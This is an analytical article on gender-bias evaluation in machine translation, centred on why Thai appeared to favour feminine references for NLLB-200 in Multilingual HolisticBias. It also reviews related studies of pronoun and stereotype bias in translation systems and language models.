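Thai has a negative value (−0.5), as the pronoun explanation would suggest. But Marathi, an Indian language with grammatical gender, has a more strongly negative one, and its 128 feminine translations are actually feminine. So a target language can score better against feminine references even when none of them are generic. Thai's value is also close to those for Czech and Romanian. Since Thai doesn't stand out on this measure, its value is weak evidence for any particular cause.

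In translation from English, every language except Thai had a lower feminine score than masculine score, including Marathi. The two measures can disagree because the English test scores a single output twice, while most of the other pairs involve two sources and two outputs. If NLLB-200 interprets the feminine version of a source sentence more accurately, or if that version's wording happens to be easier to translate, the feminine score rises whatever the references contain. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't discuss the Marathi result, so its cause remains unclear.

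A gendered source could also affect the Thai pronoun. The Spanish sentence *Soy un alcohólico* shows that the speaker is a man, which makes *phom* more likely, while *Soy una alcohólica* might lead the model to write *dichan*. In the formula, *a* is then the rate of *phom* with masculine sources and *b* is the rate of *chan* with feminine ones. More *phom* raises *a* and more *dichan* lowers *b*, and both changes increase the gap. If the model works this way, the gap from English may be below −0.5.

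In the preprint, Czech was also an exception. Costa-jussà and colleagues reported that its feminine score from English was slightly better too, and that they saw no linguistic reason for this. The final version no longer mentions Czech as an exception. The average Czech gap over all sources is 0.1 in both versions, so the gap from English was probably so close to zero that a small revision could change its sign. The Thai gap from English may be just as fragile. Neither version includes error ranges or a significance test for the translation scores.

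Some other figures changed much more between the two versions, and the pattern suggests that the missing references were the cause. The average difference for translation into Arabic fell from 11.9 to 3.8 points, and for Latvian from 8.8 to 4.1. Both languages have a masculine translation for all 325 sentences but a feminine one for only about half. The figures for German, Urdu, Spanish and Italian, which also have unequal numbers of masculine and feminine translations, changed by one point or less. Every language with equal numbers kept the same figure. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't explain the revision, but a new way of substituting for the missing references would produce this pattern. The choice of substitutes may therefore have accounted for eight points in Arabic, far more than the whole Thai difference, which stayed at −0.5.

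The reference counts make it certain that the Thai "feminine" score measures how closely the output matches generic wording, whatever the sign of the gap. A plausible reason for the sign is that NLLB-200 produces a generic pronoun more often than *phom*, which fits the distribution of the masculine translations, but a gap this small could also have come from differences in wording or from chance.

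### Which version of NLLB-200?

Anyone who wants to count the pronouns would first need to know which model produced them. Costa-jussà and colleagues write that they used the NLLB-200 model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but their link leads to a version with 600 million parameters that was "distilled", or trained to imitate a larger model. The preprint has the same mismatch.

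The link may be a mistake, and both models date from 2022. But how often *phom* and *chan* appear depends on the model. Two versions of NLLB-200 could translate the rest of a Thai sentence equally well and still use different words for "I", which would be enough to turn a small negative gap into a small positive one.

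## Does the Thai result hold for other systems and metrics?

Some later tests reproduced the Thai exception and others did not, although they all used the same dataset. Meta's speech translation model SeamlessM4T showed it on three different metrics, but a second system in the same experiment did not show it. In a 2024 comparison of two NLLB-200 models, the smaller one scored far higher against the "feminine" references than against the other set, while the larger one scored about the same against both.

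### Translation from speech

To test SeamlessM4T, its developers had a speech synthesizer read out the English sentences. The model then translated the recordings into text in 25 languages and into speech in 17. The synthesizer's output varies between runs, so the developers repeated each measurement three times and averaged the results.

They scored the text with chrF. For the spoken translations they used ASR-chrF, which computes chrF on a speech recognizer's transcript of the output. They also used BLASER 2.0, which needs no transcript. It uses a small neural network to predict how a human judge would rate the translation's meaning.

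In the comparison system, OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper-Large-v2 transcribed the English, and NLLB-3.3B, the NLLB-200 model with 3.3 billion parameters, translated the transcript.

| System | Score | Target languages | Largest gaps | Was the Thai feminine score lower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, text | chrF | 25 | Catalan 10.3, Slovak 10.1, Spanish 10.0 | no |
| SeamlessM4T, speech | ASR-chrF | 17 | Catalan 10.7, Spanish 10.0, Slovak 9.3 | no |
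| SeamlessM4T, speech | BLASER 2.0 | 13 | Spanish 0.07, German 0.03 | no |
| Whisper and NLLB-3.3B, text | chrF | 25 | Catalan 10.7, Spanish 10.3, Arabic 10.2 | yes |

On each of the three metrics the developers used, Thai was the only language in which SeamlessM4T's feminine score was not lower than its masculine score. With a chain of Whisper and NLLB-3.3B, the feminine score was lower in every language, including Thai. *SeamlessM4T* reports that the two systems otherwise had similar gaps. The chain averaged 52.7 chrF against masculine references and 47.4 against feminine ones, a relative difference of 11.2%, compared with 10.9% for SeamlessM4T. The Thai results appear only in charts, so we know their direction but not their exact size.

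The agreement between the three scores is weaker evidence than it seems. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025), the version of this work published in *Nature*, explains that the model first translates into text and then converts that text into speech, so if the text contains *chan*, the speech normally will too. The text and speech tests used slightly different search settings, so some sentences may differ, but all three scores largely reflect one set of word choices. Their agreement shows that the Thai exception doesn't depend on spBLEU, but it isn't evidence from three separate systems.

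### Why would the sign change between systems?

Only one of the two systems scored higher against the generic Thai translations. If those translations were easier to match, for example because their style was closer to machine translation, both systems should have scored higher. The difference must therefore come from the systems' own output.

The pronoun explanation would easily account for this if SeamlessM4T used the generic pronoun more often and NLLB-3.3B used *phom* more often. The Thai gap would then reflect only which of the two pronouns a system uses more often. Counting the pronouns in both systems' outputs would show whether this is right, but *SeamlessM4T* does not include such a count.

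The speaker's voice could also have contributed. Conti, Fucci and colleagues point out in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that a speech translation model may use features such as pitch to choose a gender for words that refer to the speaker. SeamlessM4T received the recording, whereas NLLB-3.3B received only Whisper's transcript, which doesn't preserve the sound of the voice. If the synthetic voice sounded like a woman's, SeamlessM4T might have avoided *phom* for that reason. One could check this by playing the same sentences in a male and a female voice and counting the Thai pronouns in each case.

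Chance is harder to rule out because we don't know how large the two Thai gaps are. They could reflect strong preferences in opposite directions, or both could be very close to zero.

### Seamless v2

Meta released a second version of the model in November 2023. Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Seamless*, tested it on the same dataset but report only averages over all languages:

| Test, with text output | SeamlessM4T | SeamlessM4T v2 |
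|---|---|---|
| From English, masculine references | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| From English, feminine references | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Relative difference | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| Into English, masculine sources | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Into English, feminine sources | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Relative difference | 3.7% | 3.3% |

The new version was slightly more robust when translating into English, but its preference for masculine forms when translating from English didn't shrink. Barrault and colleagues conclude that better overall translation can improve robustness, while overgeneralization seems to need its own techniques.

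These averages can't show whether Thai remained an exception. The average gap from English rose by about 0.1 points, from 4.9 to 5.0. Because the average covers 25 languages, a 2.5-point rise in Thai alone would be enough to cause that. Thai could have risen that much if the new version wrote *phom* more often.

The model translated "I'm a Confucianist" into French as the masculine *Je suis un confucianiste*. Barrault and colleagues would have preferred the neutral *Je suis une personne confucianiste* ("I am a Confucianist person"). A Thai translation can be just as neutral by using *chan*, but the test counts this as a match with the "feminine" references.

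### The 2024 shared task

The only exact Thai scores come from a shared task, a public competition where research groups test their systems on the same data. *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives results for two baseline text-translation systems, NLLB-600M and NLLB-3.3B, which have 600 million and 3.3 billion parameters. It reports chrF on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 is one point on the scale used so far.

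| Thai | chrF, masculine | chrF, "feminine" | Gap | BLASER, masculine | BLASER, "feminine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 0.3335 | 0.4162 | −0.0827 | 3.8589 | 3.8636 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 0.3833 | 0.3810 | +0.0023 | 3.9551 | 3.9551 |

NLLB-600M scored 8.3 points higher against the "feminine" references than against the masculine ones. NLLB-3.3B scored 0.2 points higher against the masculine references, the same direction as when it translated Whisper's transcripts. The BLASER scores follow the same pattern, but the differences are much smaller. In Thai, the smaller model scored slightly higher against the "feminine" references, and the larger model scored the same against both. In each of the other 22 languages in the table, both models scored higher against the masculine references.

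The difference between the smaller and larger models is the best evidence so far for the pronoun explanation. A better translator should score higher against both sets of references. NLLB-3.3B scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller model against the masculine Thai references but 3.5 points lower against the "feminine" ones. We would expect this if it wrote *phom* more often and the generic pronoun less often.

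In 21 of the other 22 languages, NLLB-3.3B had higher chrF scores than NLLB-600M for both masculine and feminine references. The exception is German, where the two NLLB-600M scores were probably swapped by mistake. They are 0.4397 for masculine and 0.4794 for feminine, while NLLB-3.3B has 0.4933 and 0.4528. The gaps are almost equal in size but opposite in direction, even though the BLASER score is higher for masculine with both models. In Thai, the chrF and BLASER gaps for NLLB-600M are in the same direction, so there is no similar sign of a swap.

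The pronoun could explain most of the 8.3-point gap if NLLB-600M nearly always chose the generic form and the translators had chosen the same one, but other differences in wording may have added to it. Only 238 of the 325 Thai sentences have a male form, so the pronoun would have to change the score of those sentences by about 11 points on average to cause the whole gap. In an otherwise perfect translation of "I'm an alcoholic", writing *chan* where the reference has *phom* lowers chrF by about 16 points in Thai script. The loss is smaller in longer sentences.

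These scores also suggest which NLLB-200 model produced the original Thai result. In the preprint of the original study, Costa-jussà and colleagues report a slight gap for Thai. That fits NLLB-3.3B, whose Thai gap is close to zero, better than NLLB-600M, whose Thai gap is nearly as large as its 8.9-point gap in Slovak, which runs in the opposite direction. The original study names the larger model but links to the smaller one, so the link is probably the mistake. The comparison is only approximate, though, because the original study used spBLEU.

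### The Gender Equity Score

The shared task ranks systems by a Gender Equity Score (GES), which combines translation quality with the size of the gap:

$$\text{GES} = \frac{20\times\dfrac{\text{BLASER}_m+\text{BLASER}_f}{2}}{1+\left|\text{chrF}_m-\text{chrF}_f\right|}$$

A higher GES is better. The subscripts *m* and *f* stand for masculine and feminine references. BLASER has a maximum of about 5, so multiplying it by 20 turns it into a percentage. The denominator is 1 if the two chrF scores are equal and increases as the difference between them grows.

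The GES uses the absolute value of the gap, so gaps of equal size lower it by the same factor in either direction. For Thai, NLLB-600M has a gap of −0.0827, so the formula divides its quality score by 1.0827. For Slovak, the same model has a gap of 0.0892 in favor of masculine wording, so the divisor is 1.0892. The GES therefore penalizes a system almost as heavily for matching generic Thai wording as for choosing masculine forms in Slovak.

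In GES, translation quality can easily outweigh the gap. The only group to enter the competition applied DAMA to the translation model ALMA-R. DAMA is a method that changes the weights in certain layers of a language model to reduce gender bias. The group submitted results for Czech, German and Russian, but not Thai. In Czech, its system had a slightly smaller gap than NLLB-3.3B (0.0184 against 0.0191), but a lower GES (81.7 against 83.7) because its BLASER scores were lower.

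### Are the published Thai scores reliable?

Anyone can recompute the Thai GES from the values in the table:

| | Average BLASER × 20 | Divided by | Recomputed GES | Published GES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 77.2 | 1.0827 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 79.1 | 1.0023 | 78.9 | 73.8 |

The result for NLLB-600M is close to the published one, but the result for NLLB-3.3B is 5.1 points too high. No other row in the table is off by more than about 1.4 points. A GES of 73.8 would require a gap of about 0.07, thirty times the gap between the two printed chrF scores.

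One of the printed numbers may be wrong. The table contains at least one obvious typing error, a Romanian score given as "05998." If a Thai chrF score is wrong too, NLLB-3.3B could have a substantial gap, and we can't determine its direction from the GES.

The numbers may also all be correct if the organizers computed the GES for each sentence before averaging. Suppose a system writes *phom* in one sentence and *chan* in another, with gaps of +0.07 and −0.07. The average gap is zero, but each sentence has an absolute gap of 0.07 and is penalized for it. NLLB-3.3B would then have used the two pronouns about equally often, while NLLB-600M used mostly the generic one. Computing the GES by sentence could also explain the small deviations in the other rows. However, the overview doesn't describe this step, and confirming it would require the scores of the individual sentences.

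The table is also unclear about the direction of translation. Its heading is "En-X", meaning from English, but its caption has "Gender Robustness", which in the shared task means translation into English. The heading is probably right, because the formula compares masculine with feminine references, and only translations out of English have both. The gaps for NLLB-3.3B are also close to those *SeamlessM4T* reports for the same model translating from English after Whisper: 10.7 points in both for Catalan, 10.7 and 10.3 for Spanish, and 10.9 and 10.2 for Arabic.

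If the caption were right instead, the Thai row would show how well the models translate male and generic Thai sentences into English, not which pronoun they write. Thai was unusual in that direction too. In the preprint, Costa-jussà and colleagues list it among five languages for which NLLB-200 translated the feminine versions into English about as well as the masculine ones, or slightly better.

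### Current language models

All the systems with known Thai results date from 2022 or 2023. The *Nature* article appeared in January 2025, but its gender results are for SeamlessM4T v2. A search found no 2025 or 2026 run of the Thai test on a current language model.

*Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* reports the closest experiment with a large language model, a 2023 test of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the same dataset. The prompt contained eight example sentences, each with a masculine and a feminine translation, and the model had to produce both versions of a new sentence. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write a requested gender, but not which pronoun it chooses when nobody specifies one, which is the question for Thai.

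*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) introduces new tests for Basque, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation for 1,600 languages, cites the larger successor to Multilingual HolisticBias. Neither shows whether the Thai result holds for other systems or metrics. Two models from the same NLLB family differ by more than eight points, so their results can't be used to predict how a current model would score.

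## Does a small gap mean that a model is unbiased in Thai?

No, a small masculine–feminine gap in Thai shows only that a system's output is about as close to men's wording as to generic wording. The same system may still call a doctor "he" when it translates a Thai sentence that doesn't give the doctor's gender into English, or associate women with housework when it writes in Thai. Scoring translations of "I'm an alcoholic" can't reveal either bias, because neither affects the Thai word for "I".

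### Thai as the source language

The same dataset shows a small gap for translation into Thai and a large one for translation from Thai. When NLLB-200 translated into Thai from the other languages, the masculine versions scored on average 0.5 spBLEU points lower than the "feminine" ones, but when it translated from Thai, they scored 5.2 points higher. Costa-jussà and colleagues found a larger average difference for only five of the other 25 source languages: Arabic (11.5), English (8.0), Danish and Latvian (5.8 each) and Swedish (5.7).

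The fallback rule distorts this figure too. Thai has no feminine translations, so the model received a generic sentence, and a program scored its output against a feminine reference. For example, if the source is *Chan pen khon tit lao* ("I'm an alcoholic"), it doesn't show the speaker's gender. The model has no reason to prefer *Soy una alcohólica* to *Soy un alcohólico*, but only the feminine version matches the reference. The masculine source uses *phom*, which shows that the speaker is male, so the masculine version is clearly right.

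A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let *d* be the number of points that a wrong gender costs, *m* the share of *phom* sentences that a system translates with masculine forms, and *f* the share of generic sentences that it translates with feminine forms. The difference between the two scores is then

$$\text{difference} = d\,(m-f)$$

Zero is the wrong benchmark for these sentences because even an unbiased system would have a nonzero difference. It would translate every *phom* sentence correctly (*m* = 1) and choose the feminine for half of the generic ones (*f* = 0.5). If a wrong gender lowered the score by 10 points (an invented figure), this system would have a difference of 5 points, and a system that always writes masculine forms would have a difference of 10.

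The calculation applies only to sentences that begin "I'm". If the Thai translators marked gender only in the pronoun, as the number of masculine translations suggests, the three sentence patterns differ as follows:

| Pattern | Masculine Thai source | "Feminine" Thai source | Gender of the person described |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm …" | *phom* | generic pronoun | male in the first, unstated in the second |
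| "I have friends who are …" | *phom* | generic pronoun | unstated in both, because *phom* refers to the speaker |
| "What do you think about … children?" | no pronoun | the same sentence | unstated in both |

In about 207 of the 325 sentences, neither Thai version shows the gender of the friends or children. If the output is still closer to the masculine references, the model is overgeneralizing, just as it does from English. The 5.2 points combine this preference for masculine forms with a penalty for information missing from the Thai sentences. Separate scores for each pattern would show how much each contributes, but Costa-jussà and colleagues report only the total.

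Their results for translation into English fit this explanation. English doesn't need a gender in any of the three patterns, and the generic Thai sources did comparatively well. Feminine sources scored from 4.2 points higher for Lithuanian to 24 points lower for Arabic, and Thai comes directly after Lithuanian in the chart. The problem arises when the target language requires a gender that the Thai sentence leaves out.

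### "He" or "she" in English

English does require a choice in sentences about a third person. The Hungarian *ő egy orvos* means "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation system usually writes one or the other. Researchers can then count the pronouns without references.

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, did this with Google Translate in April 2018. They put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into short sentences in 12 languages, not including Thai. None of the sentences showed the person's gender. The English output had "he" in 58.9% of cases, "she" in 11.8% and a neutral form in 15.9%. In the remaining cases, their program could not identify a pronoun.

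| Source language | "She" (%) | "He" (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Armenian | 10.0 | 82.0 | 0.7 |
| Swahili | 14.0 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Estonian | 17.4 | 72.2 | 0.5 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 66.9 | 24.4 |
| Turkish | 2.7 | 62.8 | 18.7 |
| Hungarian | 34.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| Finnish | 34.4 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 6.0 | 51.7 | 24.3 |
| Yoruba | 1.2 | 48.2 | 38.4 |
| Bengali | 16.8 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
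| Basque | 0.4 | 5.5 | 58.6 |

"He" was more common than "she" in every language. Prates and colleagues expected an uneven split, since many occupations employ more men than women, but women made up 41.3% of the workers in their statistics, far more than the share of "she" in any row. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Google Translate wrote "he" in 71.6% of the sentences and "she" in 4.2%.

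Seven of these languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese, have only generic translations in Multilingual HolisticBias. Under the fallback rule, their masculine and feminine sets would be identical, so every system would have a gap of zero. Google Translate wrote "he" 23 times as often as "she" when translating from Turkish, but the gap would not measure this kind of bias.

The wording of the source sentence also matters. The Basque sentences contained only the occupation and a verb, with no pronoun, which may explain why most of their translations were neutral. The Japanese sentences began with the words for "that person", and about a quarter of their translations were neutral.

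### Does more "she" mean less bias?

For Korean, which Prates and colleagues left out, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, proposed a single score, the translation gender bias index. Let *p<sub>w</sub>*, *p<sub>m</sub>* and *p<sub>n</sub>* be the shares of sentences that a system translates as female, male and neutral. For one set of sentences, the score is

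$$P = \sqrt{p_w\,p_m + p_n}$$

The index is the average of this score over several sets. Despite its name, the index is higher when there is less bias. A system that always writes "the person" scores 1, one that always writes "he" scores 0, and one that writes "he" and "she" equally often scores 0.5.

Cho and colleagues built 4,236 sentences by combining 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions with an informal and a formal way of referring to someone, each with and without a polite ending. Google Translate scored 0.299, Naver Papago 0.250 and Kakao's translator 0.118. Google Translate used a female form in 20% of the informal sentences but in none of the formal ones, although the formal expression, *ku salam*, literally means "the person".

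Cho and colleagues point out a weakness in their index, which is that a larger share of "she" can come from either a weaker preference for men or a stronger stereotype about women. Suppose one system always writes "he", while another writes "she" only for jobs that people associate with women, such as nurse and secretary, which make up a fifth of the list. The first system scores 0 and the second scores 0.4, so the second looks much less biased even though every "she" comes from a stereotype.

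Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used a different benchmark. They translated sentences with 742 Hungarian occupations through Google Translate in April 2020 and asked how far the pronouns departed from the actual workforce. Their formula is

$$B = \frac{E_t-E_o}{E_o}$$

*E<sub>t</sub>* is the percentage of workers whose gender doesn't match the pronoun in the translation. *E<sub>o</sub>* is the lowest percentage possible for a translator that always uses the same pronoun for an occupation. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians were women, so "she" would give the lowest error, 27%. Google Translate used "he", which gives an error of 73%, so *B* is (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7.

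Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun by this standard for 35% of the occupations, and 77% of these errors were "he" where "she" would have fitted better. It made this mistake for 67% of the occupations with mostly female workers and the opposite mistake for only 14% of those with mostly male workers. The translations matched people's beliefs more closely than they matched the workforce. For 100 occupations that Hungarians had rated as masculine or feminine in a survey, only 20 pronouns did not match the ratings.

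The two benchmarks conflict. Cho and colleagues consider a translation best when it doesn't state a gender, while Farkas and Németh count "she is a nurse" as unbiased because most nurses are women. Under Farkas and Németh's measure, a translator would also be unbiased if it wrote "she" every time for an occupation that is 60% female, although that misrepresents the other 40%. Google Translate falls short of both benchmarks, mostly because it writes "he" too often.

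### ChatGPT and Thai occupations

In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested ChatGPT's translations into English from Thai and five other languages. They worked with native speakers to write sentences about 50 common occupations. They ran the Bengali sentences on ten days, but those in Thai and the other four languages only once.

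The last column applies the Korean formula to their counts, with "he/she" as a neutral translation:

| Source language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" | Score by the Korean formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Persian | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 | 0.42 |

When translating from Thai, ChatGPT wrote "he" for doctors, engineers and bakers and "she" for nurses and therapists. It wrote "he/she" only for teachers and officers, and it never used "they". Thai still has the best score in the table because it has the most occupations translated with "she". The index therefore makes Thai look least biased, even though its translations follow the same stereotypes as those from the other languages.

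With 50 sentences and one run, a difference of three or four occupations between languages means little. But 35 against 13 is a clear imbalance, and it appears in the language where NLLB-200 seemed to have no masculine preference. The same language can therefore produce a small gap in one test and a strong preference for "he" in another. The two results come from different systems, so they don't show that one model behaves both ways.

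### Later studies of translation

*Translate With Care* tests translation from six genderless languages (Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani), using passages that mention a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. In one Turkish example, a sentence meaning "Sally and Adam are rivals" is followed by *O daha hızlı koşuyor* ("He or she runs faster"). Google Translate, GPT-4 and SeamlessM4T v2 all translated the second sentence as "He runs faster."

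The following shares are for sentences of this type, in which a stereotype might influence the choice:

| System | "He" (%) | "She" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75.3 | 19.5 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 67.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 | 60.2 | 22.3 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 57.4 | 27.3 |
| mBART-50 | 51.1 | 38.9 |
| NLLB-600M | 47.2 | 46.3 |

SeamlessM4T v2, the successor to the model that produced the Thai exception with speech, wrote "he" twice as often as "she" here. For sentences about leadership, GPT-4 wrote "he" 76.6% of the time and "she" 18.0%. Even for traits that people associate with women, "he" was more common, at 53.2% against 35.0%.

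NLLB-600M looks almost perfectly balanced, but it was also one of the weakest translators. In a separate set of sentences, the context made clear whether the pronoun meant the man or the woman. NLLB-600M got only 25% of these right, compared with 89% for GPT-4, and left out part of the sentence in 28%. Its even split could therefore come from poor comprehension rather than fairness.

Systems can learn to avoid choosing a gender. After further training on the same kind of sentences, mBART-50 used a neutral pronoun in 93.4% of the test cases where a stereotype might influence the choice. However, it also produced unnatural English such as "One runs faster" and scored slightly lower on ordinary text.

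*Translate With Care* appeared in 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* provides newer evidence, from 2026. All the systems in that study systematically favored masculine forms when translating Basque words for occupations into languages with grammatical gender, though more strongly for some occupations than others.

### Stereotypes in Thai text

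A model can also be biased without translating anything. In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) tested six language models for stereotypes in English, Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Thai. They used Google Translate to translate 1,042 examples from CrowS-Pairs, an American set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group mentioned, such as women or men.

For each sentence, they added up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the words that stay the same in both versions. If *PS(s)* is this sum for the original sentence and *PS(s̄)* the sum for the altered one, the bias score over *N* pairs is

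$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl|PS(s_k)-PS(\bar{s}_k)\bigr|$$

*W* is the average size of these sums across all five languages. A score of 0 means that changing the group makes no difference to the model. The scores for gender were as follows:

| Model | English | Russian | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 52.6 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| XLM-R | 41.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
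| XGLM | 20.4 | 26.4 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.0 | 40.9 | 14.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| LLaMA 3 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 11.5 |

The Thai score is higher than the English one for all six models, though only barely for XGLM. Zhou and Lu see no clear pattern of gender bias in Thai. They argue that Russian shows more bias because its verbs and adjectives mark gender, while the Thai *khao* can mean "he" or "she". Their figures do little to support this, since Thai scores higher than Russian for three models and lower for the other three.

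However, the scores are hard to compare between languages. Because the formula takes absolute values, a model that preferred the opposite of every stereotype would score as high as one that preferred the stereotypes. *W* is the same for every language, so the Thai scores would also rise if the sums were larger in Thai, for example because the models split Thai words into more pieces. Machine translation could lower them, because two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" may become the same Thai sentence with *khao*, which makes the difference zero.

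Zhou and Lu think Qwen 2.5 lacks proper support for Thai, and they attribute its low Thai scores to a lack of understanding, not a lack of bias. If they are right, a model's poor command of a language can make it look fair, as may also be the case with NLLB-600M.

### Other languages with neutral pronouns

Better-controlled tests also find stereotypes in other languages without grammatical gender. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) followed first-person sentences such as "I am emotional" with either "the man said" or "the woman said". This works in Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian because these languages still have nouns for men and women. The test failed in Turkish, where the words for "the man said" would have to come before the quotation.

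For each sentence, Rowe and colleagues calculated how much of the probability a model gives to the male version when only the two versions are possible. They averaged this share separately for stereotypes about men (*q<sub>m</sub>*) and about women (*q<sub>f</sub>*), then divided one by the other:

$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

A value of 1 means that stereotypes make no difference on average, and a higher value means that the model follows them. Unlike the score by Zhou and Lu, this measure shows the direction of the preference. It also separates stereotypes from a general preference for one gender. In Swedish, for example, the model Aya 8B gave the male version 21% of the probability for stereotypes about women and 38% for stereotypes about men. It gave the female version a higher probability in both cases, but it still followed the stereotypes.

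Across 28 European languages, the models associated women most strongly with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. The associations were stronger in larger models, and additional training to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken them.

Two studies cover Asian languages whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested four models with questions about professions, academic subjects, colours and sports. The differences between men and women were consistently greater in Persian than in English. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) used questions in Filipino. The stereotypes it lists for SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat, a model for Southeast Asian languages, include women being homemakers and being more emotional than men.

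These tests mostly use fixed sentences or questions. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared direct questions with free writing. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They then had the models write scripts and other media about an unnamed person doing each job or task.

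When asked directly, five general-purpose models gave answers that averaged 44% male and largely agreed with a survey of 695 people. In the media the models generated, the average was 66% male. The largest change was for cooks, from 16% to 79%.

The shift towards men was significant in Swahili and Yoruba, whose pronouns are the same for men and women. It was also significant in Hindi, which has grammatical gender, but there was no shift in Hausa, which also has grammatical gender. In English, prompts about the same three countries outside the US produced only small, statistically insignificant shifts. Grammatical gender therefore doesn't predict where the bias appears, and an English test would have missed much of it.

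In Swahili and Yoruba, readers have to infer a character's gender from names, nouns or the story itself. Kazemi and colleagues identified it with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which may also guess from stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini matched two human readers 97% of the time on examples where they agreed on a gender. Stories where the character's gender was unclear counted as neither male nor female.

This study did not include Thai, so we don't know whether GPT-5.1 would also write more about men in Thai. The same method would work there, because Thai stories also contain names and words such as *phuying* ("woman").

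### How Thai chatbots refer to themselves

The pronouns and polite particles that a chatbot uses in Thai can also mark it as male or female. For example, ending its answers with *khrap* marks it as male even if it never says "I".

The translation test can't measure this habit. If a system adds *khrap* to a translation and neither reference has a particle, the extra word lowers both scores equally, so the gap stays the same even though the translation now sounds as if a man were speaking.

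A+ Alliance's *Investigating Thai NLP to detect Gender Inequalities in AI Chatbots* announces a study of how chatbots present themselves in logistics, finance, retail and platform services, by a team from Chulalongkorn and Srinakharinwirot universities. According to the announcement, female personalities are more common in chatbots, while people associate male figures with dependability and authority. The announcement describes a plan and includes no counts of pronouns or particles.

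*Impact of Chatbot Characteristics to Perception of Social Commerce Visitors* (Panmanotham, 2019) examines how a chatbot's perceived gender and formality affect shoppers' satisfaction and their opinion of the service. In Thai, an experimenter could change the chatbot's perceived gender without changing its formality by switching between *khrap* and *kha*, but not by switching between *phom* and *dichan*, which also differ in formality.

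Researchers could get the missing numbers by asking a chatbot the same questions in Thai many times, without assigning it a persona, and counting *phom*, *dichan*, *khrap* and *kha* in its answers. They would need to count answers from company chatbots separately, because a developer may have chosen the persona.

### When leaving gender out is the right choice

There is a good argument that a generic Thai translation is correct, because *Chan pen khon tit lao* leaves the speaker's gender open, just as "I'm an alcoholic" does. Unlike a Spanish translator, a Thai translator doesn't have to add a gender, so a woman who reads the Thai sentence isn't described as a man. On this view, the small Thai gap reflects a real advantage of the language, and it would be odd to criticize a system for using it.

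Several of the studies support this argument. Cho and colleagues give their highest score to translations that leave gender out. Costa-jussà and colleagues consider going from a stated gender to an unstated one generally safer than the reverse. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* reports that the effect of gender was weaker and less systematic for translation into Basque. When translating from English, some systems did slightly better with feminine sentences and others with certain kinds of masculine sentences.

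The argument is strongest for English sentences that don't state a gender. Cho and colleagues warn that when the source does state one, a neutral translation can lose information that the reader needs. For example, translating "She is a doctor" with *khao* is harmless if the text has already introduced the woman by name, but the reader loses her gender if "she" was the only clue.

Translation can also add a gender that the Thai text leaves out. Farkas and Németh note that translation systems often use English as a bridge between two other languages. A gender-neutral Thai sentence about a doctor might then become "he is a doctor" in English and a masculine sentence in Spanish.

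Neutral pronouns can also hide unequal treatment. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women but has more and less respectful ones. When Ghosh and Caliskan had ChatGPT translate pairs such as "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" into Bengali, it gave the men the more respectful pronoun.

In Thai, leaving gender out is fair only if a system does so no matter who the sentence describes. Suppose it writes *phom* whenever the speaker is wealthy or has a master's degree, and *chan* whenever the speaker is a homemaker or a refugee. These choices can cancel each other out when the masculine–feminine gap is calculated, but counting the pronouns separately for each description would reveal the stereotype.

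## Can the gap be compared from one language to another?

Not directly. A system can have a gap of 11 points in Spanish and 5 in Russian even if it chooses the masculine equally often in both languages. The formula for the Thai pronouns shows why, if we apply it to masculine and feminine forms in general:

$$\text{gap} = s\,d\,(m-f)$$

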